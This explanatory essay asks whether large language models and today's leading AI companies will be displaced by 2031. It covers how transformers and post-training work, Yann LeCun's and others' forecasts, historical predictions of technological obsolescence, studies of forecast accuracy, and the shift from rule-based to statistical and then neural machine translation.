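# Will today's AI techniques and leading AI companies be displaced within five years?

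## What would count as today's AI techniques becoming obsolete?

Most of what people call artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 runs on large language models, which are computer programs that developers train to predict text and then train further to be useful. These models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, tools that write software, and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human oversight. A handful of companies make the best models. Some AI researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expect large language models to be obsolete within about five years. Some commentators expect a company that does not exist yet to become the leader in AI.

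Neither prediction can be checked yet, because "obsolete" and "lead" are both too loosely defined. "Obsolete" could mean that nobody uses a method any more, or only that something else has taken over its main job. A large language model also combines several methods of different ages, and some of them might be replaced while others remain in use.

### What a current system consists of

The neural network is the foundation of today's AI techniques. It is a large set of simple processing units joined in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. A sentence or an image enters as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. Deep learning is a way to find good weights for a network with many layers. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how wrong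 the output is, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules for the task. The first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The transformer is a particular design for such a network. The standard networks for language before it were recurrent: they processed a sentence one word after another, and because each step needed the result of the step before, the work was hard to spread over many processors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and relied on an operation called attention, which relates all the positions in a text to one another at once. For each token (a word or a piece of a word) the network computes three lists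 of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, which gives a score for how relevant each of them is. It then scales the scores, converts them into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In symbols, with Q, K and V for all the queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

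Several of these operations, called heads, run side by side. One head may pick up grammar while another picks up meaning, according to the *Transformers* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. It scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, more than two points above the previous best. The computation that attention requires rises steeply with the length of the text, which is one reason people look for a successor, but most leading general-purpose models are still transformers.

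A transformer becomes a language model by training to predict the next token in a text. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Formally, training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) treats this objective as the fundamental one for modern language models. Developers call this stage pre-training, and it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

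Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then ask people to rank several of its answers to the same request, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. Human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to those of much larger models without this training.

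Reasoning training is the most recent layer. It replaces the human judge with an automatic check. A program runs the model's code or compares its answer with a known result, and the outcome is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that this makes the reward model unnecessary wherever a program can do the checking. Developers use such rewards to train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to training after the pre-training stage and to extra computation at the time of use. Developers still use human feedback. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) combined it with reasoning training by having models reason at length before answering and a learned reward model grade the answers, and found clear benefits in ordinary chat.

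Developers can change most of these layers one at a time. Recurrent networks predicted text before transformers did, and automatic checks partly replaced the reward model without any change to the underlying network. But abandoning neural networks would also mean abandoning transformers, which are a type of neural network.

Half of the dispute is therefore about how deep the change must go. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists much the same layers as steps in the development of present systems and asks how far back a new paradigm would have to branch off. On his account, the two best-known sceptics give different answers. LeCun thinks that the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broad as a human mind, may still use deep learning but will not be a large language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus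 expects a combination of deep learning and something else. A system that proved LeCun right would leave the bottom layer in place, and it would be odd to call that the end of today's techniques without saying which ones.

### Out of use, out of the centre, or extended

People also disagree about what has to happen to a layer for it to count as displaced. The strongest claim is obsolescence, which means that hardly anyone would choose the method for new work. Replacement is a weaker claim, which means that a new method becomes the central component of the best systems, though the old one may still be used elsewhere. Extension means that developers keep the method and add to it, as they did when they applied reasoning training to pre-trained transformers.

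Image recognition shows how much obsolescence and replacement can differ. The older method was the convolutional network, in which each unit takes its input from a small neighbourhood of the picture. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, recall that these networks dominated the field's benchmarks for almost a decade. They still led when Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into patches and fed the patches to a plain transformer as if they were words. With about a million training images, the transformer scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. With 300 million, it reached 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, while the best convolutional rival scored 88.4 or 88.5%. The two were effectively tied on accuracy, but pre-training the transformer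 took about a fifth as much computing time.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, wrote that vision transformers had "quickly superseded" convolutional networks as the state of the art in image classification. They then modernised an ordinary convolutional network piece by piece until it was competitive with transformers again. A year later, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a convolutional network on roughly four billion images and reached 90.4% accuracy. Training took about 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips, and they estimated that a transformer with 90.2% accuracy would need about 120,000. Their network suited those chips particularly well, so the comparison may favour it a little. Even so, they saw no strong evidence that transformers perform better in a fair comparison, though they acknowledged the practical advantage that transformers can use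 similar components for several kinds of data.

Convolution is still in use. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) lists convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two among the main lines of current research, and *VisionHOPE* (2026) points to recent convolution-style designs that remain competitive. Convolutional networks lost first place between 2020 and 2025 but did not become obsolete, so whether a 2020 forecast of their decline was right depends on which of those outcomes it predicted. They may have lost first place for reasons that had little to do with what convolution could ultimately achieve. Later vision transformers also took back some of convolution's emphasis on local structure, which blurred the line between old and new. A successor to today's language models could well keep much of their design in the same way.

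### A method is not a company

The prediction about companies is separate from the one about techniques, because an established company can develop a new method and a newcomer can win with existing ones. By the end of 2031, either, both or neither of today's techniques and leading companies could have been displaced.

| | Large language models still central | A new technique central |
|---|---|---|
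| **A company that exists in 2026 leads** | A present-day firm such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is in front with a better language model. | A present-day firm adopts the successor, wherever it came from, and holds or takes first place with it. |
| **A newcomer leads** | A company founded in 2027 or later wins with language models, through cheaper training, better data or a better product. | A company whose founders built it around the successor passes everyone else. |

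The transformer's own history fits the top right of this table. Most of its inventors worked at Google, and the paper describing it came out in 2017. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Alexander considers the design's first commercial success. The most visible gains therefore went to a different firm from the one that published the technique, though OpenAI was already two years old when the paper appeared.

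That is a single case, and the two predictions are probably not independent. A break in technique might help newcomers, because established firms' experience would count for less. But Astral Codex Ten argues that any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it computing power that its inventors may lack. Which effect is larger matters a great deal for the bottom right of the table but hardly at all for the bottom left.

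### Base rates and reference classes

A common starting point for a forecast is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The cases chosen for comparison are called the reference class. For example, an insurer who knows only a driver's age starts with the accident rate for drivers of that age and adjusts it as more facts come in. But the same driver also belongs to other reference classes, such as people in her town or people with her make of car, and the accident rates of these classes differ.

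The choice matters at least as much with AI. Four of the landmarks on Alexander's list fall between 2010 and 2024. Counting all four gives one big change about every four years up to 2026. If such changes arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is about 71%. Counting only deep learning and the transformer gives one every eight years, and a chance of about 46%. Neither number is a usable forecast, because both counts start in a year with an event in it, which pushes the rate up, and both rest on very few cases. They also count new methods, while a forecast of obsolescence needs a reference class of methods that were displaced. Human feedback and reasoning training, for example, were adopted without displacing the transformer.

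### Two claims to check in December 2031

Forecasters have already written questions in roughly the right form. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) specifies a method, a measure and a date, January 1, 2027. The question opened in May 2024, and its 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%. However, it covers only one layer, architecture, and one field, natural language processing, and it doesn't define what counts as a transformer. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market modelled on a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, uses the term "Transformer-like", so people could dispute whether a closely related architecture qualifies.

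A better test comes from another market question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer*. It counts a model, including a hybrid, as a transformer if attention layers pass most of the information between positions in the input. This definition is broad because it accepts variants that need less compute, such as linear attention. A rule that accepted only the original 2017 form of attention could class the same hybrid as a successor.

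The window for both claims runs from 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2031, and what counts is the position on the closing day.

> The technique claim is that large language models are no longer the central component of the best AI systems. It is judged on the best general-purpose system from each of the five highest-ranked developers on the most widely used independent index that combines many tests. The claim is true if, in at least three of those five systems, most of the problem-solving is done by something other than a network first trained to predict text, alone or together with images and sound.

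A system that solves problems by some new method and uses a language model only to put the results into words would count in favour of the claim. A language model with new kinds of training on top would count against it. The same check works for the other layers. For the transformer, the question is whether attention still does most of the mixing of information between tokens in at least three of the five systems. For deep learning, it is whether the systems are still produced by adjusting weights to reduce error. Obsolescence needs a stricter threshold. It would be reasonable to call a method obsolete if fewer than one in ten of the general-purpose models released during 2031 use it, though any figure is somewhat arbitrary.

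> The company claim is that the company in first place did not exist on 31 December 2026. First place means either the highest score on the same index or the largest annual revenue from AI models and the products built on them, and forecasters must say which they mean.

The two measures can easily pick out different companies. A renamed firm, a merger of existing firms or a subsidiary of one does not count as new, and neither does a start-up founded in 2024 or 2025, however small it is today. If one established laboratory overtakes another, the leader has been displaced, but the company claim is still false. For the claim to be true, a new company must reach the top within five years of its founding.

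## Who has predicted this, and how have such predictions turned out?

The prediction that language models will be displaced within five years comes mainly from Yann LeCun. He developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He has made the prediction at least twice, in different words.

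### LeCun's five years

In a May 2023 talk at Northeastern University, LeCun predicted that in five years nobody "in their right mind" would use autoregressive language models, according to a blogger's notes (bitdribble, 2023, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*). These models write one token at a time, as ChatGPT does. The five years end in May 2028.

LeCun's reason was that errors compound. Suppose each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover from this. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and practically zero for 1,000. But the argument depends on both assumptions, and the second fails if a model can check its steps and correct its mistakes, which reasoning training encourages. The notes also mention a chain of thought as a possible remedy, though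 it isn't clear whether that was LeCun's remark or the blogger's. If it was LeCun's, his 2023 criticism didn't cover the reasoning models people use now.

LeCun made the better-known version of this prediction in January 2025 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, after an audience member asked what AI would look like in five years. According to the Forum's transcript, he gave large language models a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them. The transcript garbles the qualification that followed, which AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) gives as "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

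With that qualification, the forecast is of replacement rather than obsolescence, but LeCun later dropped the qualification. Asked in the same session about language models that fake agreement with their trainers' values, he said the models are "not going to be with us five years from now". He also made part of the timetable conditional, saying that systems of a completely different kind would exist within three to five years if Meta's research plan succeeded on the schedule he and his colleagues hoped for.

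It seems fairest to judge LeCun by the qualified version of his forecast, since he gave it in direct answer to a question about the next five years. Its deadline falls between January 2028 and January 2030. A successor that took over in 2031 would meet the December 2031 deadline for the technique claim but would be too late for his forecast.

### Does the deadline keep moving?

LeCun's forecasts only partly fit the common complaint that the predicted event is always five years away. His second statement came twenty months after the first, and its outer deadline was also twenty months later, January 2030 instead of May 2028. But the 2025 statement also gave an inner deadline of three years, January 2028, which is slightly earlier than the date he gave in 2023. Neither forecast has come due. As of October 2026, the first has about nineteen months left. Taken literally, it looks very likely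 to fail, because it requires almost everyone to stop using the models on which most current AI products depend.

In 2026, LeCun has mostly talked about what language models cannot become. At Davos in January, he said that they would never reach humanlike intelligence and that AI needed a completely different approach, though the article reporting this gives no date for the change (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In an April talk, he called the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He was a little softer in June, when he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that building better language models could be one path, but a slow one, and that the audience shouldn't expect a dramatic change within a year (Observer, 2026, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind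 Today’s A.I. Race*). At another Paris conference in July, he again called the models useful but incapable of real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

His most specific recent forecast is that by early 2027 the need for a change of paradigm will be obvious to everyone. He made it in an interview covered by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, and added that a solution would not necessarily exist by then. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs* also reports the early 2027 date. This prediction has the earliest deadline, but it will be hard to score because "obvious to everyone" is never literally true and nobody has said what share of researchers would be enough.

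LeCun makes a larger retreat in the same interview. As 鉅亨網 describes his proposal, he wants to keep language models as the language layer rather than replace them with the new method. They would still do whole tasks by themselves where language is the medium of reasoning, as in code, mathematics and paperwork. A new component would predict and plan in the physical world. In Seoul on 12 October, he again said that the next breakthrough would not come from language models, but granted that they are very good at programming and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

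This matters when scoring LeCun's prediction. The usual tests of general-purpose AI contain a lot of code, mathematics and text, so language models could still do most of the problem-solving on them even if his division of labour came about exactly as he describes it. He would then be right about robots, but the claim that language models had lost their central place would be false.

LeCun also has more at stake than he did in 2023 and 2025, when he was promoting a line of research inside a company that also built language models. Since then his own start-up has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, on the premise that the rest of the industry is pursuing the wrong method. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, discussed LeCun's warnings about rival laboratories alongside his fundraising. His financial stake is a reason to give little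 extra weight to each repetition of his view, but not to doubt his sincerity, since he held the view years before he had investors.

### Expecting a breakthrough is a weaker claim

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that something better than the transformer is waiting to be found. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him telling students that he would bet on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (long short-term memory networks, the leading recurrent design before 2017). The quotation has no date or time horizon, and the bet is a figure of speech.

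As it stands, Altman's remark could be proved right but not wrong. It also concerns a different part of the technology from LeCun's forecast, since a new architecture trained to predict text would still be a large language model. The remark seems less of an admission against interest than people sometimes suggest. OpenAI has built its business on transformers, but it would be free to adopt a better design, and the head of a research company has good reason to tell students that large discoveries remain.

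Dubach is more cautious about timing. He doesn't know whether the transformer will stay dominant for two years or five, but is fairly confident that humans won't design its successor alone.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position between Altman's and LeCun's. At Davos in 2026 he said that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed before artificial general intelligence, which he put five to ten years away. According to Kahn, the gaps Hassabis named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. A breakthrough in any of these might replace language models, but developers could just as easily add it to them. Hassabis did say that the first system to reach artificial general intelligence won't be built exactly like today's, but almost everyone in the field could agree with that.

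### A winner nobody has founded yet

The best-known forecast that new companies could displace today's leaders is from February 2025. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) compared the contest between chatbots with the browser wars of the 1990s and called it a "good possibility" that the company behind the winning bot had yet to be founded. The article gave no deadline or probability and said the winner could also be OpenAI or one of the established giants, so hardly any outcome would prove it wrong. If a company founded in the summer of 2025 won, that would support Axios' forecast, but the company would not count as a newcomer under a test that starts at the end of 2026.

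Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, had made a bolder claim four months earlier, in October 2024, just after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. In *Why OpenAI's $157B valuation misreads AI's future*, one of the firm's investors argued that "the most valuable companies of the AI era don't exist yet". The article argued that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, are expensive to train and lose their value quickly, so selling them was becoming a race to the bottom. Specialised applications, however, could turn whole service industries into software. The firm counted more than 20 application companies from the cloud era with over $1 billion in revenue, and suggested that AI might produce more than 100.

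This forecast is about where the money will go, so it could be correct even if OpenAI, Google or Anthropic still had the best model in 2031. An application company can become very valuable using a model it rents. The forecast's measure of success is company value rather than test scores or revenue, and it has no deadline.

The firm openly says that it invests in AI start-ups, that its current holdings fit its view, and that it has unannounced stakes in a few companies that build models. As an investor in young companies, it needs other people to believe that they can win.

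Venture investment in new AI laboratories is not good evidence that they will probably displace today's leaders, because a fund can back a company it expects to fail. Axios explains that most of these companies will fail, but a few investors will own an early stake in something enormous. If a stake would return fifty times its cost on success and nothing otherwise, the investor breaks even on average when the chance of success is 2%.

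| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, May 2023 | Nobody sensible will use autoregressive language models | May 2028 |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible will use language models as the central component | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| LeCun, mid-2026 | Everyone will see the need for a new paradigm | Early 2027 |
| Altman, undated | An architecture as large a gain as the transformer remains to be found | None |
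| Hassabis, January 2026 | One or two more breakthroughs may be needed before general intelligence, five to ten years away | 2031 to 2036 |
| Foundation Capital, October 2024 | The most valuable AI companies do not exist yet | None |
| Axios, February 2025 | The winning company may not exist yet | None |

Only LeCun has predicted that language models will be displaced by a specific date. Neither of the predictions about companies includes a deadline, and people who repeated them added the five-year limit found in popular versions.

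### Earlier obituaries for neural networks

In March 1995, LeCun signed as witness to a bet on a prediction very like his own. Vladimir Vapnik, a colleague at Bell Labs, bet another colleague, Larry Jackel, a fancy dinner that by March 2005 "no one in his right mind" would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Vapnik had an interest in the outcome, since he had co-invented the support vector machine, a rival method with much tidier mathematics.

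Vapnik lost the bet as worded, because in 2005 a minority of researchers, some of them at Microsoft, still used convolutional networks of the 1990s type to recognise handwriting and faces. But he had predicted the decade's trend quite well. By 2005 support vector machines and related methods had pushed neural networks to the margin of machine learning, and many researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end. If he had bet only that they would lose their central place, he would have had a good case for winning the dinner. Then, in 2012, a large convolutional network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks became the basis of the field.

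Geoffrey Hinton, another of the founders of deep learning, said in 2017 that researchers should throw away backpropagation and start again. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error so that training can correct it. The journalist Steve LeVine reported Hinton's remarks in *Artificial intelligence pioneer says we need to start over* (2017). Hinton was now "deeply suspicious" of the procedure. He doubted that the brain learns this way, and he suspected that learning without labelled examples would require abandoning it.

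The second suspicion soon proved wrong. Developers use backpropagation to train language models on ordinary, unlabelled text, where the next word serves as the correct answer. Hinton published an alternative procedure in 2022, but the leading laboratories did not switch to it. By 2023 he was saying that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. His 2017 remark, though, was advice about where to look. He gave no date and never said that deep learning would stop working.

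In January 2019, Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review made a more explicit forecast in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. She traced the rise and fall of methods through the abstracts of AI papers and suggested that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end. Each decade seemed to have had its own dominant technique, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different. The forecast hasn't strictly failed, since the decade has three years left, but nearly eight years later deep learning is more dominant than it was then.

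Gary Marcus is the critic people quote most often on this question, and he is easy to misquote. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten concerns, including the method's need for large amounts of data and its weak handling of cause and effect. He concluded that deep learning would have to be supplemented with other techniques to reach general intelligence, but said explicitly that researchers need not abandon it. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that making networks larger would not be enough to make them trustworthy, and recommended combining them with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and symbols.

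If the wall in the title meant that progress would stop, the prediction soon failed. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 in March 2023, and both came from the approach Marcus was criticising. His complaints about reliability have held up much better, because language models still invent facts. Marcus also claims some vindication because current systems use outside programs such as calculators and code interpreters, which he counts as symbolic components. He is partly right, but developers added those tools to language models and kept the models at the centre, so by the definitions used here, this extended deep learning.

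Marcus's case shows why the claim that a technology has limits should be scored separately from the claim that it will be replaced. Every technology has limits, and a critic who lists them carefully will usually be right about several. But a technology is displaced only if somebody produces something that does its main job better before its users work around its faults. Hinton and Marcus pointed to real weaknesses in neural networks, and in the years that followed, the most successful responses to those weaknesses also used neural networks.

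### Mainframes, Linux, Flash and film

Predictions of this kind have a longer record in other parts of computing. In 1991 Stewart Alsop, a columnist at the trade magazine InfoWorld, predicted that the last mainframe would be unplugged on 15 March 1996. Mainframes are the large central computers that banks, airlines and governments use for their records, and networks of small computers were then taking over much of their work. IBM was still selling mainframes in 2002, when Alsop posed for its annual report to acknowledge his mistake, and it launched a new model in 2025. As with Vapnik's bet, a weaker prediction would have been more accurate. Mainframes did stop being the centre of the computer industry, but customers kept using them for work where reliability was especially important.

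Andrew Tanenbaum, a leading academic expert on operating systems, told an online discussion group in January 1992 that Linux, then a few months old, was obsolete. He objected that its core was one large program, when specialists had already settled on splitting the core into small parts, and that its author had tied it to Intel's x86 family of processors. He expected simpler processor designs to replace x86, and wrote that in five years everyone would be running a different free system on a different chip. In 1997 most personal computers still had x86 processors, and Linux went on to run most of the world's servers. Tanenbaum described expert opinion accurately, but he underrated how much a large body of users and software can help a design that experts dislike.

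Some predictions of replacement did come true. In 1981 Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, led a study that concluded that digital photography could replace film and that the company had about ten years to prepare. Digital photography did replace film, but digital cameras did not outsell film cameras in the United States until 2003. Steve Jobs argued in *Thoughts on Flash* (2010) that open web standards would win out over Flash, Adobe's software for video and animation on web pages. Adobe gave up on Flash for mobile browsers the following year and ended all support for it in December 2020. Jobs had some influence over this outcome, because Apple had kept Flash off the iPhone.

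In a 2006 talk called *Tape Is Dead, Disk Is Tape, Flash Is Disk*, the database researcher Jim Gray predicted that memory chips would take over the role of hard disks, and that disks would take over the role of magnetic tape. He was right about chips, which replaced disks in most laptops, but large organisations still buy tape for archives because it is cheap.

A prediction of this kind has also come true in AI. At a 2015 workshop, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared natural language processing to a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, as Christopher Manning recounts in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015). Within about four years, neural networks had displaced the older statistical methods on nearly all the field's standard tests.

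| Prediction | Deadline | Was the old method obsolete? | Did it lose its central place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak study, 1981: digital could replace film | About ten years to prepare | Nearly, but later | Yes, about twelve years after that |
| Alsop, 1991: no more mainframes | March 1996 | No | Largely |
| Tanenbaum, 1992: other chips and systems in place of x86 and Linux | 1997 | No | No |
| Vapnik, 1995: nobody sensible will use 1995-style neural networks | March 2005 | No | Yes, until 2012 |
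| Gray, 2006: chips for disks, disks for tape | None | No | Disks in laptops, yes |
| Jobs, 2010: open standards will beat Flash | None | Yes, by 2020 | Yes |
| Lawrence, 2015: deep learning will flatten older language methods | None | In some uses | Yes |
| Hinton, 2017: start again without backpropagation | None | No | No |
| Hao, 2019: the deep learning era may be ending | The 2020s | No | No |
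| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Not predicted | No |

None of the three predictions that named a year for the old method's disappearance came true on time. Two of them look much better if judged by whether the old method lost its central place, the weaker standard LeCun adopted when he qualified his prediction at Davos. The clearest successes were predictions with no date, which had unlimited time to come true.

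Gray, Jobs and Lawrence, whose predictions succeeded, also all pointed to a successor that already existed and was beating the old method at part of its job. Hinton called for a method that nobody had yet found. Predictions that point to an existing rival can still fail, as Alsop's and Tanenbaum's did, but the lack of one seems to be a bad sign for a five-year deadline. LeCun's forecast is closer to Hinton's, since he expects the successor to come out of research that is still under way.

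These ten cases don't give a reliable percentage, because how a prediction turned out affects whether people remember it. People remember Alsop because he named a day, was completely wrong, and was then photographed eating his words. Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, is remembered for predicting that the internet would collapse in 1996, then putting the printed column in a blender and swallowing it in front of an audience. Correct predictions that floppy disks or dial-up modems were on their way out get forgotten because they now seem obvious. Failed predictions are also more likely to come up because the technologies they dismissed still have users. Both effects make forecasts of obsolescence look worse than they were. A third effect makes them look better, because a forecaster who turns out to be right will remind people of it, and may have made several other predictions that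 nobody wrote down.

### What studies of forecasting have measured

The remedy is to choose the predictions before looking at the results. Richard Albright did this in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using a list of one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Judges found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright linked this to long, steady trends in the underlying technology, above all the falling cost of computing.

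Two later studies found a similar advantage for computing. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), asked experts to score forecasts from the 1990s of the military technology that would appear by 2020. The experts judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those that aim at physical effects. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins, in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts did better when they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods.

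Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts drawing on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. So when experts such as LeCun and Altman predict a better method, their belief that it exists deserves more trust than their date for it. Forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it, which is some reason not to assume that every bold forecast is too early.

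The record on AI itself is less encouraging, though most of it can't be scored yet. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of these dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, a claim people still repeat. But in 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error. The analysis had read a column as marking experts when it recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

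None of these four studies gives a separate hit rate for predictions that an existing technology would become obsolete. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations, Kott and Perconti scored forecasts of new military technology, and Armstrong and Sotala collected predicted dates for human-level AI. The 80% hit rate for computing is therefore a poor guide to LeCun's chances. It covers forecasts that something would exist within 33 years, and many of them benefited from a cost trend already visible in 1967.

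For a forecast of replacement to come true, the new method must arrive by the deadline and also take over the old one's main job by then, while the old one's developers keep improving it. For example, someone who thought a working successor to language models was 80% likely by 2031, and that it would have an even chance of taking over by then if it arrived, should put replacement at 40%. Both inputs are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and the forecasting studies provide no evidence for estimating the second.

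## How often has AI replaced its main technique?

Between 1981 and 2025, the leading method changed a total of eleven times across four long-studied fields of AI: machine translation, speech recognition, image recognition and game playing. One change came in the 1980s, none in the 1990s, two between 2005 and 2007, and eight between 2011 and 2021.

These fields are useful to study because most had public tests or matches, so it is fairly clear when a new method overtook an old one. Three dates matter for each change: when the main idea appeared in print, when the direct forerunner (the work the winning system built on most closely) was published, and when the method took the lead.

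### Machine translation

In 1980, translation programs ran on rules. Linguists wrote a dictionary and a grammar for each pair of languages, and the program used them to take a sentence apart and rebuild it in the other language. Systran, the best-known commercial system, worked this way. In 1988, a group at IBM proposed having programs learn how to translate from existing translations instead. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1990) described the method more fully.

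IBM's program, Candide, treated a French sentence f as if somebody had first written it in English and a noisy telephone line had turned it into French. It then searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(f | e) × P(e)

The first term measures how well the English accounts for the French, and the second how plausible it is as English. Berger, Brown and colleagues estimated the first from about 2.2 million sentence pairs, mostly from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, and kept some hand-written rules, for example for names and numbers (*The Candide System for Machine Translation*, 1994). In a 1993 evaluation by the US defence research agency, five years after IBM's first proposal, Candide beat Systran on fluency, by 0.580 to 0.540. Systran, which used the old method, was still better on the more important measure, how much of the meaning came through, by 0.743 to 0.670.

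By 2005 the statistical method was well ahead. In that year's evaluation by the US standards agency, NIST (2005), Google's statistical system scored 51.3 for Arabic on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human translations. Systran's rule-based system scored 10.8, and five other research groups scored between 39.7 and 46.6. For Chinese, Google scored 35.3 and Systran 14.7. NIST warned against treating the results as a product test, and BLEU tends to underrate rule-based systems, but the gap for Arabic seems too wide to come from the measure alone.

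Products changed more slowly. In *The machines do the translating* (2005), Och wrote that many commercial companies still relied on large sets of handwritten rules. Google was still licensing Systran's software at the time, and Och's team had replaced it with statistical models by October 2007, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011).

The next change was much faster. Researchers had tried small neural translators in the 1990s with little success, and later used neural networks as components of statistical systems. In 2014 several groups published recurrent networks that did the whole translation. These were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes skipped part of a sentence. They were competing with phrase-based systems, which used statistics to translate short runs of words. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and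 colleagues, 2016), perhaps the first neural system to beat a leading phrase-based one did so by only 0.5 BLEU.

Two years later, neural systems were winning competitions. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) report first place or a tie for first in five of the eight translation directions they entered at the field's annual contest. That August, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, by the contest's organisers, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), still listed all four online services in the comparison as statistical. In September, Wu and colleagues announced a neural system that made on average 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based system in a test on simple, isolated sentences.

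By 2017 SYSTRAN, a company that had once led machine translation with rule-based systems, had switched to neural ones. *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes its entries in that year's WMT translation contest. Among systems trained only on the contest's own data, the University of Edinburgh's neural entries tied for first in 11 of 12 translation directions, according to *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017).

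Recurrent networks then led translation for only about a year. The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system, a convolutional network, and 26.3 for Google's recurrent one. Both earlier scores came from combining several models. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training the transformer took about an eighth of the computation that Google's combined system needed.

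The transformer dropped recurrence but kept many other existing techniques. Google's 2016 translation system already used attention, split rare words into pieces, and had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Like the transformer, it also had an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation.

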